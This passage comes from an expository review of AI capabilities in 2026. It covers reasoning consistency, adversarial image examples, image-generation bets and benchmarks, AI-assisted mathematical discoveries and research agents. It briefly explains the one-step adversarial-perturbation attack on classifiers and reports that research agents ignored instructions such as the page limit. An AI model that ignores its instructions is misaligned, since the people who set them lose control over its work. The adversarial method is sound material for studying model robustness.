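C(*c*₁, 4)/15 × C(*c*₂, 4)/15 × C(*c*₃, 4)/15 × C(*c*₄, 4)/15,

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to pick four of the *c* correct tries and 15 is the number of ways to pick any four of the six. A question contributes 1 if the model got it right all six times, 1/3 for five times, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. One mistake in 24 tries therefore cuts the family's score to a third.

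The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Whether that drop is steep depends on the strict score one would expect from a model that makes mistakes at random.

| Model | Right on one try | Expected if all 16 tries are independent | Expected if only the four questions are independent | Actual strict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 90% | 92.4% |
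| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 84% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 84% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 81% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 77% | 80.5% |

If every try had the same independent chance of success, the strict score would be the single-try score raised to the 16th power, or about 60% on average. The models did far better because their mistakes were concentrated in a few questions that they repeatedly got wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra got 97.9% of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5% right all four times, so asking it again rarely changed the result.

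However, among the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any mistake had mistakes in only one of the four questions. If a model simply lacked some skill, it would fail all four questions that needed it, and the strict score would stay close to the single-try score of 97%. The fourth column instead estimates the strict score from each model's measured consistency on single questions, assuming that failing one question doesn't change the chance of failing the others. These estimates are within a few points of the actual scores.

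This is brittleness in the Apple researchers' sense, since the model solves three versions of a problem and repeatedly fails the fourth. But different models tended to fail the same version. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same version, which drew 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three versions together drew 11 wrong answers.

Models from three companies are unlikely to have the same gap in their memorised examples by accident, though their training data must overlap. It seems at least as likely that some variants are harder in ways people don't notice. Most of the mistakes involved misreading a picture, and a change that doesn't affect the logic of a question may still hide part of one object behind another.

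### Questions chosen because models failed them

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They added two more models for the variants. They also wanted each failure to look absurd. The scores therefore can't measure how often a model fails at everyday questions, and the true rate is probably much lower.

The filter was less strict than it sounds. Five models with four tries each make 20 attempts, and even if every attempt had a 97% chance of success, at least one would fail 46% of the time. Some questions must have been included because of chance failures. For the models on the panel, this creates the same problem that Davis found in Alexander's retest of GPT-3, which reused only questions that the older model had missed.

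Sixteen of the 18 models in the main comparison came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions, so their scores are fairer, though these models may still share weaknesses with their predecessors on the panel. The fairest comparison over time uses models that were never on the panel. Strict scores rose from 54.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 86.9% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and from 49.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for its successor, Fable 5.2.

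Some models did much better when they reasoned at greater length, mainly on text problems. On mathematical and rule-following questions, Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 55.1% at its low setting to 97.5% at its high setting. Its average reasoning length across the whole test rose from 29 tokens to about 6,600. On questions about pictures, the same change of setting raised its score by only three points.

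The mistakes most like those in *GSM-Symbolic* had become rare. In about 8% of the wrong answers, a model gave the standard solution to a familiar riddle after the researchers had changed a crucial detail, or accepted a false premise. These were less than 1% of all tries by the 18 models, even though the questions were chosen to trip models up. An AI judge assigned the causes, so both figures are approximate. A model that relied on pattern matching would make such mistakes, but they are so rare that it is hard to believe the best models answer most questions this way.

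### People make some of the same mistakes

Kelly and colleagues also gave each original question to four people, who could use only pen and paper or a plain notepad. People were right 90.8% of the time on the questions in the final test, but this overstates their accuracy because the researchers had removed every question that fewer than three of the four solved. Three of the four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

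So on a single try, the best models did better than people on a test that the researchers designed to expose models' weaknesses. Nobody measured whether people would be right every time. If a person had an independent 90.8% chance of answering each question correctly, they would get all four questions in a family right on one try only 68% of the time. This estimate is rough, because human mistakes may well cluster in particular questions too, but it gives no reason to assume that people would beat 85.8%.

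Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios about everyday cause and effect, each with a blank and two possible words to fill it. In one, the soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Changing one word, so that the soup is on the table, reverses the right answer. Both people and models did well on the first version and badly on the second.

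People averaged 71%. They were better at working out directions when a city was north of Ali than when a painting was, though the geometry is the same. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people answered that the coffee would get colder, but fewer than 1% gave that answer when the coffee was replaced with stew. People and Google's Gemma 4 12B mostly found the same types of problem hard, with a correlation of 0.89.

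Carelessness can't explain all of these errors. A second group of 70 people saw some of the questions twice. Those who got one wrong the first time were much more likely to get it wrong again, and some defended their wrong answers.

A few of these answers may be more reasonable than they look. People don't usually mention that someone turned on a stove unless it affects the stew, or that some kiwis are small unless the size matters. Assuming that every detail is relevant therefore works well in conversation, but it leads to mistakes on tests that include irrelevant details. Models that learned from human writing would probably pick up the same habit.

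Studdiford and Lupyan also looked inside the models for the source of the shared mistakes. They took each attention head, a separate part of a model's attention mechanism, and replaced its activity with its activity on a slightly different prompt. Some heads affected the answer mainly when an incidental word changed, such as "painting" to "mountain", and others mainly when the relation changed, such as "north" to "south". Switching off the heads that responded to incidental words made Gemma's answers much less like people's, while switching off those that responded to relations had less effect than switching off heads at random.

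They concluded that people and models both rely heavily on pattern matching for everyday reasoning. The evidence is good for the models they inspected but indirect for people, whose brains they didn't examine. Song and colleagues trace human-like biases in models partly to human writing in the training data and partly to further training on the preferences of people who have the same biases. If so, a model could make the same mistakes as people without reasoning the way they do.

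The comparison still weakens the common argument that failing after an irrelevant change proves a model doesn't reason. By that standard, the people who thought the stew would get warmer don't reason either. Few critics would accept that, so they have to say either that such failures are compatible with reasoning or that models also fail in some way that people don't.

Studdiford and Lupyan accept that someone who makes one of these mistakes can think again and see what went wrong. Critics can therefore give the second answer, that reasoning is this ability to correct oneself and fast answers were never a good test of it. The evidence on whether models can correct themselves is mixed. Gemini 4 Carbon became far more consistent on text problems when it wrote more working, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on the larger puzzles even with long chains of thought.

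Some mistakes by models don't resemble human ones. Song and colleagues distinguish failures in which a model copies a human bias from failures in which it lacks a skill that people have. Only the first kind can be excused on the grounds that people make the same mistakes. In Google's test, models often did best on the types of question that people found hardest. People did worst at logical deduction, which models nearly always got right, while models did badly at counting objects, which people found easy.

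The strongest models in Studdiford and Lupyan's comparison were also the least like people. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, because they avoided many of the mistakes people made. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't tell whether these models had more abstract rules or had simply learned better patterns.

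## Recognising and drawing images

Neural networks were making strange mistakes with pictures years before ChatGPT. In the 2010s their usual task was classification, in which a network takes a picture and assigns a probability to each of perhaps a thousand labels. By the middle of the decade they rivalled people on the standard tests, but researchers soon found ways to make them fail.

### Small changes and odd angles

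An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives it the wrong label. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Ian Goodfellow and colleagues made such pictures in a single step. For every number in the picture, they worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error. They then moved all the numbers by the same tiny amount in the harmful direction:

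altered picture = *x* + ε sign(∇ₓ*J*),

where *x* is the original picture, *J* is the network's error and ε is the size of the change. In their best-known example, which appears in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a panda became a "gibbon". In a test on handwritten digits, one network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered pictures, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

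Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny, designed changes to a picture can fool networks because networks behave too much like simple weighted sums. A colour picture 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers. If all the weights in a sum are the same size, tiny changes to every number that all push the sum in one direction have about 390 times the typical effect of random changes of the same size, which mostly cancel out. A network can therefore cope well with random noise and still fail on designed noise.

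Image-recognition systems can fail on objects seen from unusual angles, even when nobody is trying to fool them. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rotated 3D models of familiar objects and found that networks misclassified 97% of the possible poses of objects they easily recognised in normal poses. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, showed people and models pictures of objects in unusual poses and gave them two labels to choose from, so guessing would score 50%.

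| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, shown the picture for 0.04 seconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The test was somewhat unfair to the classifiers, because nearly half of the rotated pictures were ones that another network had got wrong. On the rest, the classifiers averaged 80%, still far below people. They seemed to rely more on details than on overall shape, and mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs.

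Gemini's score shows that not all neural networks have this weakness. Ollikka and colleagues couldn't tell whether Gemini used a better method or had trained on different data. The newest models they tested date from 2024, but views that hide part of an object still cause mistakes. In Google's *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues found partly hidden or overlapping objects in 16% of the cases where a model failed a question. They didn't include adversarial examples, so their scores don't measure how well current models would resist an attacker.

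### A bet on five pictures

Image generators have the reverse task of drawing a picture from a description. In 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw most of the things in a prompt but often failed to combine them correctly, an ability known as compositionality. When asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew the right shapes and colours but arranged them wrongly.

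Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. A reader called Vitor replied that the problem needed "an actual internal world model" and was probably as hard as building general intelligence. In June 2022 they bet $100 on five scenes:

1. In stained glass, a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth.
2. In oils, a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat.
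3. In digital art, a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail.
4. In a 3D render, an astronaut in space holding a fox that is wearing lipstick.
5. In pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball.

On 1 June 2025, the best model available to them would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win if, for at least three scenes, one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The table follows Alexander's account in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2025).

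| Date | Model | Scenes right | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3, cut to 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | Midjourney | 0 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 | Alexander and Gwern |

Alexander announced victory after the Imagen result, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Imagen wouldn't draw people, so robots took their place. Alexander counted the pictures of the cat, the llama and the basketball as successes, but readers protested, and Surge AI, a company whose staff rate the output of AI systems, offered to judge. It found no bell on any llama's tail and no robot that was recognisably a farmer, and most of the basketballs weren't red, so Alexander withdrew the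 claim and agreed to wait.

When Surge AI tested newer models in January 2024, DALL-E 3 drew the cat correctly in nine pictures out of ten and the farmer in two, but never got the other three scenes right. Midjourney failed in all 50 of its pictures. DALL-E 3 came close with the fox, so Surge AI showed two of those pictures to people who hadn't seen the prompt. They described one as a fox in lipstick floating near an astronaut. In the other, the astronaut was holding the fox, but they took the lipstick for a tongue or a cherry.

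Imagen 3 did well enough by Alexander's count to win him the bet, though its fox had no lipstick and its raven picture wasn't stained glass. Alexander couldn't reach Surge AI's judge and let the bet continue. On the final day, ChatGPT 4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first attempt. Gwern, the referee the two had named, agreed that Alexander had won.

The bet was easier than it sounds because it allowed ten tries per scene. A model that gets a scene right only one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten tries. Passing three scenes that way would have shown only that a model could sometimes combine the parts, so ChatGPT's five first-try successes are much better evidence. But Alexander's original forecast of a few months was wrong, since even Imagen 3 came two and a half years later.

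### Is composition solved?

Alexander also asked ChatGPT to draw a harder scene, in which a fox in lipstick held a basketball and read a newspaper while a raven with a key sat on its shoulder, but ChatGPT failed. Alexander compared this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expected the problem to go away when models could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and continue.

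A day later, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered composition. He asked the same model for five characters on a stage, among them a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row, once giving the bear two heads and the bicycle one wheel. The five scenes in the bet had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar examples. Marcus blamed limits built into language models and predicted that people would still easily find such failures at the end of 2027.

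Larger tests support Marcus's denial. GenEval, a 2023 benchmark, tests models on simple prompts, such as three objects of one kind or one object to the left of another. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, had people check the pictures and found that scores had risen from 42.5% for Stable Diffusion 2.1, released in 2022, to 96.7% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. They wrote 800 harder prompts by combining objects, colours, materials, numbers and relations at random, such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo. The best models got 85.3% of the individual parts right, but no model got more than 35.8% of whole prompts right.

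This gap mostly reflects ordinary errors adding up. The prompts have between three and ten parts, and a model that got each part right 85.3% of the time, independently of the others, would get about 38% of whole prompts right. The low score can therefore mostly be explained without assuming that models also break down when prompts get long. However, the models did worst on counts, positions and actions such as one animal chasing another. Positions and actions describe how objects relate to each other, so Marcus's complaint still has some merit.

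*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) presents a much harder test with 801 prompts. One asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement. GPT-Image-1, the generator behind ChatGPT 4o's pictures, scored 5.2 out of 100. Its three successors scored 6.0, 10.2 and 14.9, and the best image generator, Google's Nano Banana Pro, scored 23.9.

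Hu and colleagues published these prompts after the models came out, so training on leaked prompts can't explain the improvement. They also found that part of the difficulty is working out what to draw. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each prompt first, the newest GPT-Image model's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. The score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 on prompts with a hidden calculation, such as the dice, but fell from 18.4 to 12.5 on spatial and three-dimensional prompts. A clearer description therefore doesn't fix the trouble with placing things in space.

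The best result, 40.5, came from GPT-6 Astra, a language model that wrote program code to draw each picture. The pictures were less attractive, but their accuracy counts against the claim that the limits are inherent in language models. It counts less against Marcus's wider case for combining networks with symbolic software, since ordinary software carried out the drawing instructions. These scores are a poor guide to how models handle everyday requests, because Hu and colleagues looked for prompts that leading models would fail.

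Some failures do look like pattern matching. In 2022, when asked for an astronaut and a fox wearing lipstick, DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut, presumably because people wear lipstick more often. *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?* (Lei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested this bias towards the familiar with 1,092 scenarios. Each had an ordinary version, a version that changed a law of nature and described the result, and a version that changed the law but left the model to work out the result. Every image model scored lower when the law changed. The small open model SANA 1.5 fell from 0.82 on the ordinary version to 0.35 on the second and 0.23 on the third, while Nano Banana Pro's scores fell much less.

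The scoring exaggerates the drop, because a picture of the changed world automatically gets zero if the model failed the ordinary version. But Lei and colleagues found that replacing an object's usual name with a description improved the results. This suggests that a familiar word tends to make the model draw what usually goes with it, even when the prompt asks for something else.

### Why looking is harder than reasoning

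Models that answer questions about pictures also have trouble with position and counting. In Google's test, 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture, including 31% from misjudging a position, direction or path and 23% from miscounting. Many were nearly right, and more than half of the counting errors were off by one or wrong in a single detail.

Longer reasoning did little to help. Averaged over 18 models, a higher reasoning setting raised the strict score by only 1.9 points on counting objects, compared with 29.7 on logical deduction and 28.5 on following strict instructions. A lack of room for improvement can't fully explain the small gain, since Gemini 4 Carbon scored only 69.9% on visual questions even at its high setting.

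*MIRL* (2026) offers a plausible reason. A model tends to describe a picture first and then reason from its description, so if the description leaves out a mug, no amount of further reasoning will count it. In the notation of information theory,

I(*a*; *X* | *q*) ≤ I(*D*; *X* | *q*),

which means that, for a question *q*, the answer *a* can contain no more information about the picture *X* than the description *D* does. This is strictly true only if the model reasons from the description alone. A transformer's attention can return to the picture at every token, so more reasoning could help in principle if the model used it to look again.

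In a typical design, a network called a vision encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a connecting layer passes these to the language model. The system may misread a picture because the encoder misses a detail, or because the language model receives the detail but fails to use it.

*Sophon* (Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher, 2026) tested these possibilities with pictures of red and blue dots. The two sets of dots formed the same pattern, except that one had been shifted, rotated or resized, and models had to say how they differed. The pictures contained no familiar objects to offer clues. Four small open models scored between 47% and 52%, about what guessing would give, although such models score 85% to 94% on tests with everyday objects. One answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about rotation. People scored 84% to 94%, and three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic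 and Google scored 77% to 83%.

Gazak and colleagues then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the right direction from the networks' internal numbers. The probes were right 83% to 85% of the time in the encoders, and 80% to 86% at the point where the language model produces its answer. So the small models were guessing even though the information they needed was available at that point. They could do the reasoning, since they scored about 40 points higher when they received the dots' coordinates as text. Rotation is a partial exception, because probes of the encoders were right only 57% to 78% of the time on it, compared with at least 97% for shifts and changes of size. This suggests that the encoders lose some of the information about rotation.

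Further training on 1,000 examples brought the small models up to the leading models' overall level. Nearly all of the gain came from changes to the language model's early and middle layers, while the encoders hardly changed. This is good evidence that the models' design allowed them to answer correctly and that ordinary training hadn't taught them to use the visual information they had, much as Bai and colleagues found with multiplication. But models trained with dots on a square grid did no better with dots on a circular one, so they hadn't learned a general rule for comparing positions.

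Models may also rely too heavily on words. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) concludes that models tend to ignore the picture when they answer questions about it. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) estimates that, at the layer where the answer forms, about 82% of the useful information comes from language alone and 6% from vision alone. The picture may contribute more than 6%, because earlier layers may already have turned visual information into a form that counts as language. If models do rely too heavily on words, a better image encoder would help less than a better way of combining images and text.

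These experiments can't show which explanation applies to the leading models, whose weights are private. Outsiders can still measure performance, which has improved quickly in newer models. On the visual questions in Google's test, Claude Fable's strict score rose from 30.5% for version 5.1 to 62.4% for version 5.2. GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2%, slightly above its own 88.9% on reasoning and language.

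## What the systems do in research and at work

In 2026 language models helped to settle several problems that had defeated specialists for decades. The tests described so far use questions whose answers the testers already know, but nobody can have put the answers to these problems in the training data. Critics often say that language models can only recombine what they have seen. If that means adapting solved examples to similar questions, models should have made no progress on these problems. For three of them, it is fairly clear what people had tried before.

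### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, each point has 16 others at a distance of √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid until that distance becomes one unit gives about 8*n* pairs. Numbers that are the sum of two squares in more ways give more pairs, but the gain grows more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, so the number of pairs would eventually fall below *n*^1.01, *n*^1.001 and so on as *n* grows.

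In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its general-purpose models had proved Erdős wrong. The company had tried the model on a collection of his problems. For infinitely many values of *n*, the proof gives arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. Since *n*^0.014 doesn't reach 10 until *n* is about 10^71, nobody was likely to discover this by drawing examples or searching small ones by computer.

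Nine mathematicians explain the proof in a companion paper, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The points of an ordinary grid correspond to the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. The proof uses larger number systems instead, in which each number corresponds to *f* points, one on each of *f* planes. Some special numbers lie exactly one unit from the origin on every plane. The proof collects the numbers that fall inside a certain region, then keeps only their points on the first plane. If two of these numbers differ by a special number, their points on the first plane are one unit apart.

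The resulting set has at most *B*^*f* points and at least about *A*^*f* pairs, where *A* is larger than *B* and neither depends on *f*. The number of pairs is therefore at least about the number of points raised to the power log *A* / log *B*, an exponent greater than 1.

Most of the proof's ingredients were already in the literature. Number theorists knew how to build the infinite sequence of number systems it needs, and others had used such sequences to design codes and pack spheres. The new step was to let the number system keep growing in this problem. The model produced the mathematics in one go, and people then improved the presentation with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Alon and colleagues checked, shortened and generalised the argument. They also found part of it needlessly complicated. The model had controlled the factorisation of many different primes in the larger systems, but Sawin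 saw that one prime was enough.

### Three points with the same destination

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that turn a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map stretches space near each point. Where it isn't zero, the map is reversible nearby, meaning that points close to each other never land in the same place. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible.

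On 20 July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a map in three variables for which this is false. It sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

((1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*).

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Checking this takes a few minutes. Finding the map is harder, as the mathematician Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026). The determinant of a map like this could have more than 1,000 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel. A map of this size has far fewer coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search was unlikely to find it.

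Mathematicians soon found a more natural way to see why the map works. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. But a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly. As long as the two polynomials have no root in common, it stays clear which roots belong to which polynomial, and the multiplication is reversible nearby. Turning this into a counterexample requires a slice of these pairs that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. One kind of slice is, but Tao has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for why. The conjecture was still open in two dimensions when Tao wrote.

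It is less clear here how much the model did alone. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which confirmed the result with proof-checking software, reports that the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* says Alpöge found the map using Fable. The case is good evidence of what a mathematician can do with a model, but weaker evidence of what a model can do alone.

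### A shortcut through old work

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and decades of research had improved on it only slightly. Many computer scientists assumed that nobody could lower the exponent, and used this assumption to argue that other problems were hard too. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowers it to 1.9992 with an algorithm that Claude discovered. The paper also lowers the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network from 3 to 2.9995. The 3SUM result matters because it disproves the assumption, but it makes almost no practical difference, since *n*^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than *n*² for a list of a billion numbers.

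Earlier researchers had shown how to convert both problems into a problem about triangles in a network, mainly to argue that the triangle problem must be hard. Claude's algorithm solves a version of the triangle problem quickly, so the same conversions now speed up the original two. This version amounts to multiplying an *N* × *D* table of numbers by a *D* × *N* one when only *N*²/√*D* of the *N*² results are needed. Computing those results one at a time takes about *N*²√*D* steps, and multiplying the whole tables takes slightly more than *N*². The new algorithm takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps. It starts from a multiplication method published in 1982 and leaves out operations that contribute only to unneeded results.

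Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried the same approach with different algebraic identities, but it hadn't worked. The 1982 method relies on a 1981 identity that happens to have the right properties. After Claude found the algorithm, they worked to understand it, simplified and strengthened it, and derived faster methods for other problems. Claude also verified the main results in the proof checker Lean.

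### What counts as new

These results rule out the claim that models can only repeat answers from their training data or adapt close variants. Nobody knew the answers beforehand, and most experts probably believed the wrong answer on unit distances. The number theorist Arul Shankar, one of the nine who wrote the companion paper, concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

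The unit distance proof and the 3SUM algorithm both combine existing tools in a new way, so one can still make the weaker claim that AI systems only recombine what is already known. But a great deal of human mathematics does the same, and anyone who calls this a limit needs to name a kind of work that recombination can't produce.

One candidate is building new theory. Several of the nine experts OpenAI consulted thought a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer mathematically than a counterexample, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*. Another of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, told the magazine that models can spend longer than mathematicians in difficult territory without being overwhelmed. Part of their advantage may therefore be that they persist with ideas people would have dropped. This would help most with problems that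 a single successful construction can settle.

These are also selected successes. One solved problem from a collection doesn't establish a success rate, and news reports rarely cover failed attempts. Successes are easy to pick out in mathematics because a proof is either valid or not, and software can often check it. Mistakes do get through without a formal check. OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts on 7 October, the day after releasing a large batch, because a sign error had undermined one argument and work that depended on it. It revised 14 others the same day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

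### Tasks that researchers hand over

OpenAI has also estimated how often its coding agents succeed at the everyday tasks its researchers give them. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, groups the tasks by how long they would take a person. The table gives the estimated share that agents completed without human intervention, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

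| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These tasks aren't a random sample of research, although nobody picked them for the agents' success at them. Researchers presumably delegate work that they expect an agent to manage, so the success rate on all their work would probably be lower. OpenAI cautions that researchers may also have changed what they delegate. The rise exaggerates the agents' improvement if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents get wrong, but understates it if better results encouraged them to delegate harder tasks.

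Success varied widely by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The other 75% would include any tasks that agents finished after a person stepped in, so *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) is too harsh in calling it a failure rate. Such help was common on longer tasks. In OpenAI's previous report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

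The researchers still value the agents. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months. But The Rundown AI also reports complaints about "AI slop" and poor research judgement. Interviewees discussed some of the ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra and credited them to people, but said that Codex had helped generate key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One interviewee had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in coming up with ideas.

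Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion, though they measure something different. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings behind this estimate, which is a reason for caution.

### Would it work again?

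An agent with a 46% success rate might always complete the same 46% of tasks and fail the rest, or it might have a 46% chance on every task. In the second case, three independent attempts at a task would produce at least one success 84% of the time. That would make the agent much more useful, but only to someone who could tell which attempt had succeeded. A proof checker makes this easy, but for other work a person may have to examine all three attempts, which could take longer than doing the task.

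Checking the work of AI agents already takes up much of the time they save. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on updating old scientific programs. The agents could modernise the programs and make them faster, but much of the work moved from writing code to verifying the results.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether longer projects turn out the same way when repeated. It covers five agent runs on research questions from two unpublished papers: two pilots, two full attempts with Claude Opus 4.8, and a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. The agents failed in much the same ways each time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation, and running them again would probably not have helped.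 Five runs are too few to estimate how often an agent would succeed.

### Judged by the people who asked the question

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test AI agents on research that no program can grade. They chose two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from the data used to train a model for tables. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and full web access. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

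Both agents handled the engineering without help, apart from one bug in the supporting software. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The research itself was poor. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with ideas much like the original authors', then abandoned them after small tests on data they had made up or picked by hand. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no such signal existed, which its reviewer called "a huge leap". Both left more than half of their model budget unspent.

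This is nearly the opposite of the persistence that Tsimerman saw in mathematics. A possible reason is that a mathematician or a model can identify exactly which step of a proof fails, while it takes judgement to decide whether an experiment disappointed because the idea was wrong or because the test was too small.

The comparison wasn't entirely fair to the agents. The original researchers had spent months on their questions, knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Six days is also a short time for a conference paper. But the agents didn't use the resources they had and ignored simple instructions, including the nine-page limit. Those faults don't depend on a reviewer's taste. Two papers are a very small sample, and stronger models have come out since.

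### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), three of the people behind that experiment, expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use verifiable tasks. If the gap is real, those tests make such automation look closer than it is.

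There is reasonably good evidence of a gap. A model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in May, and by August agents given six days had failed to produce a publishable paper. The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Showing growth would require measuring open-ended work at least twice, and the rejected papers are a single measurement, which Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat with newer models. OpenAI's figures cover seven months, but they combine both kinds of work and don't measure the difference between them.

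Those figures don't fit neatly into the two categories either. Software can test whether code for serving models gives the right output and how fast it runs, yet agents succeeded at this work only 25% of the time. They did well at monitoring a training run, which seems to need at least some judgement. A skill that is easy to check is probably easier to train, but a model may still not have learned it.

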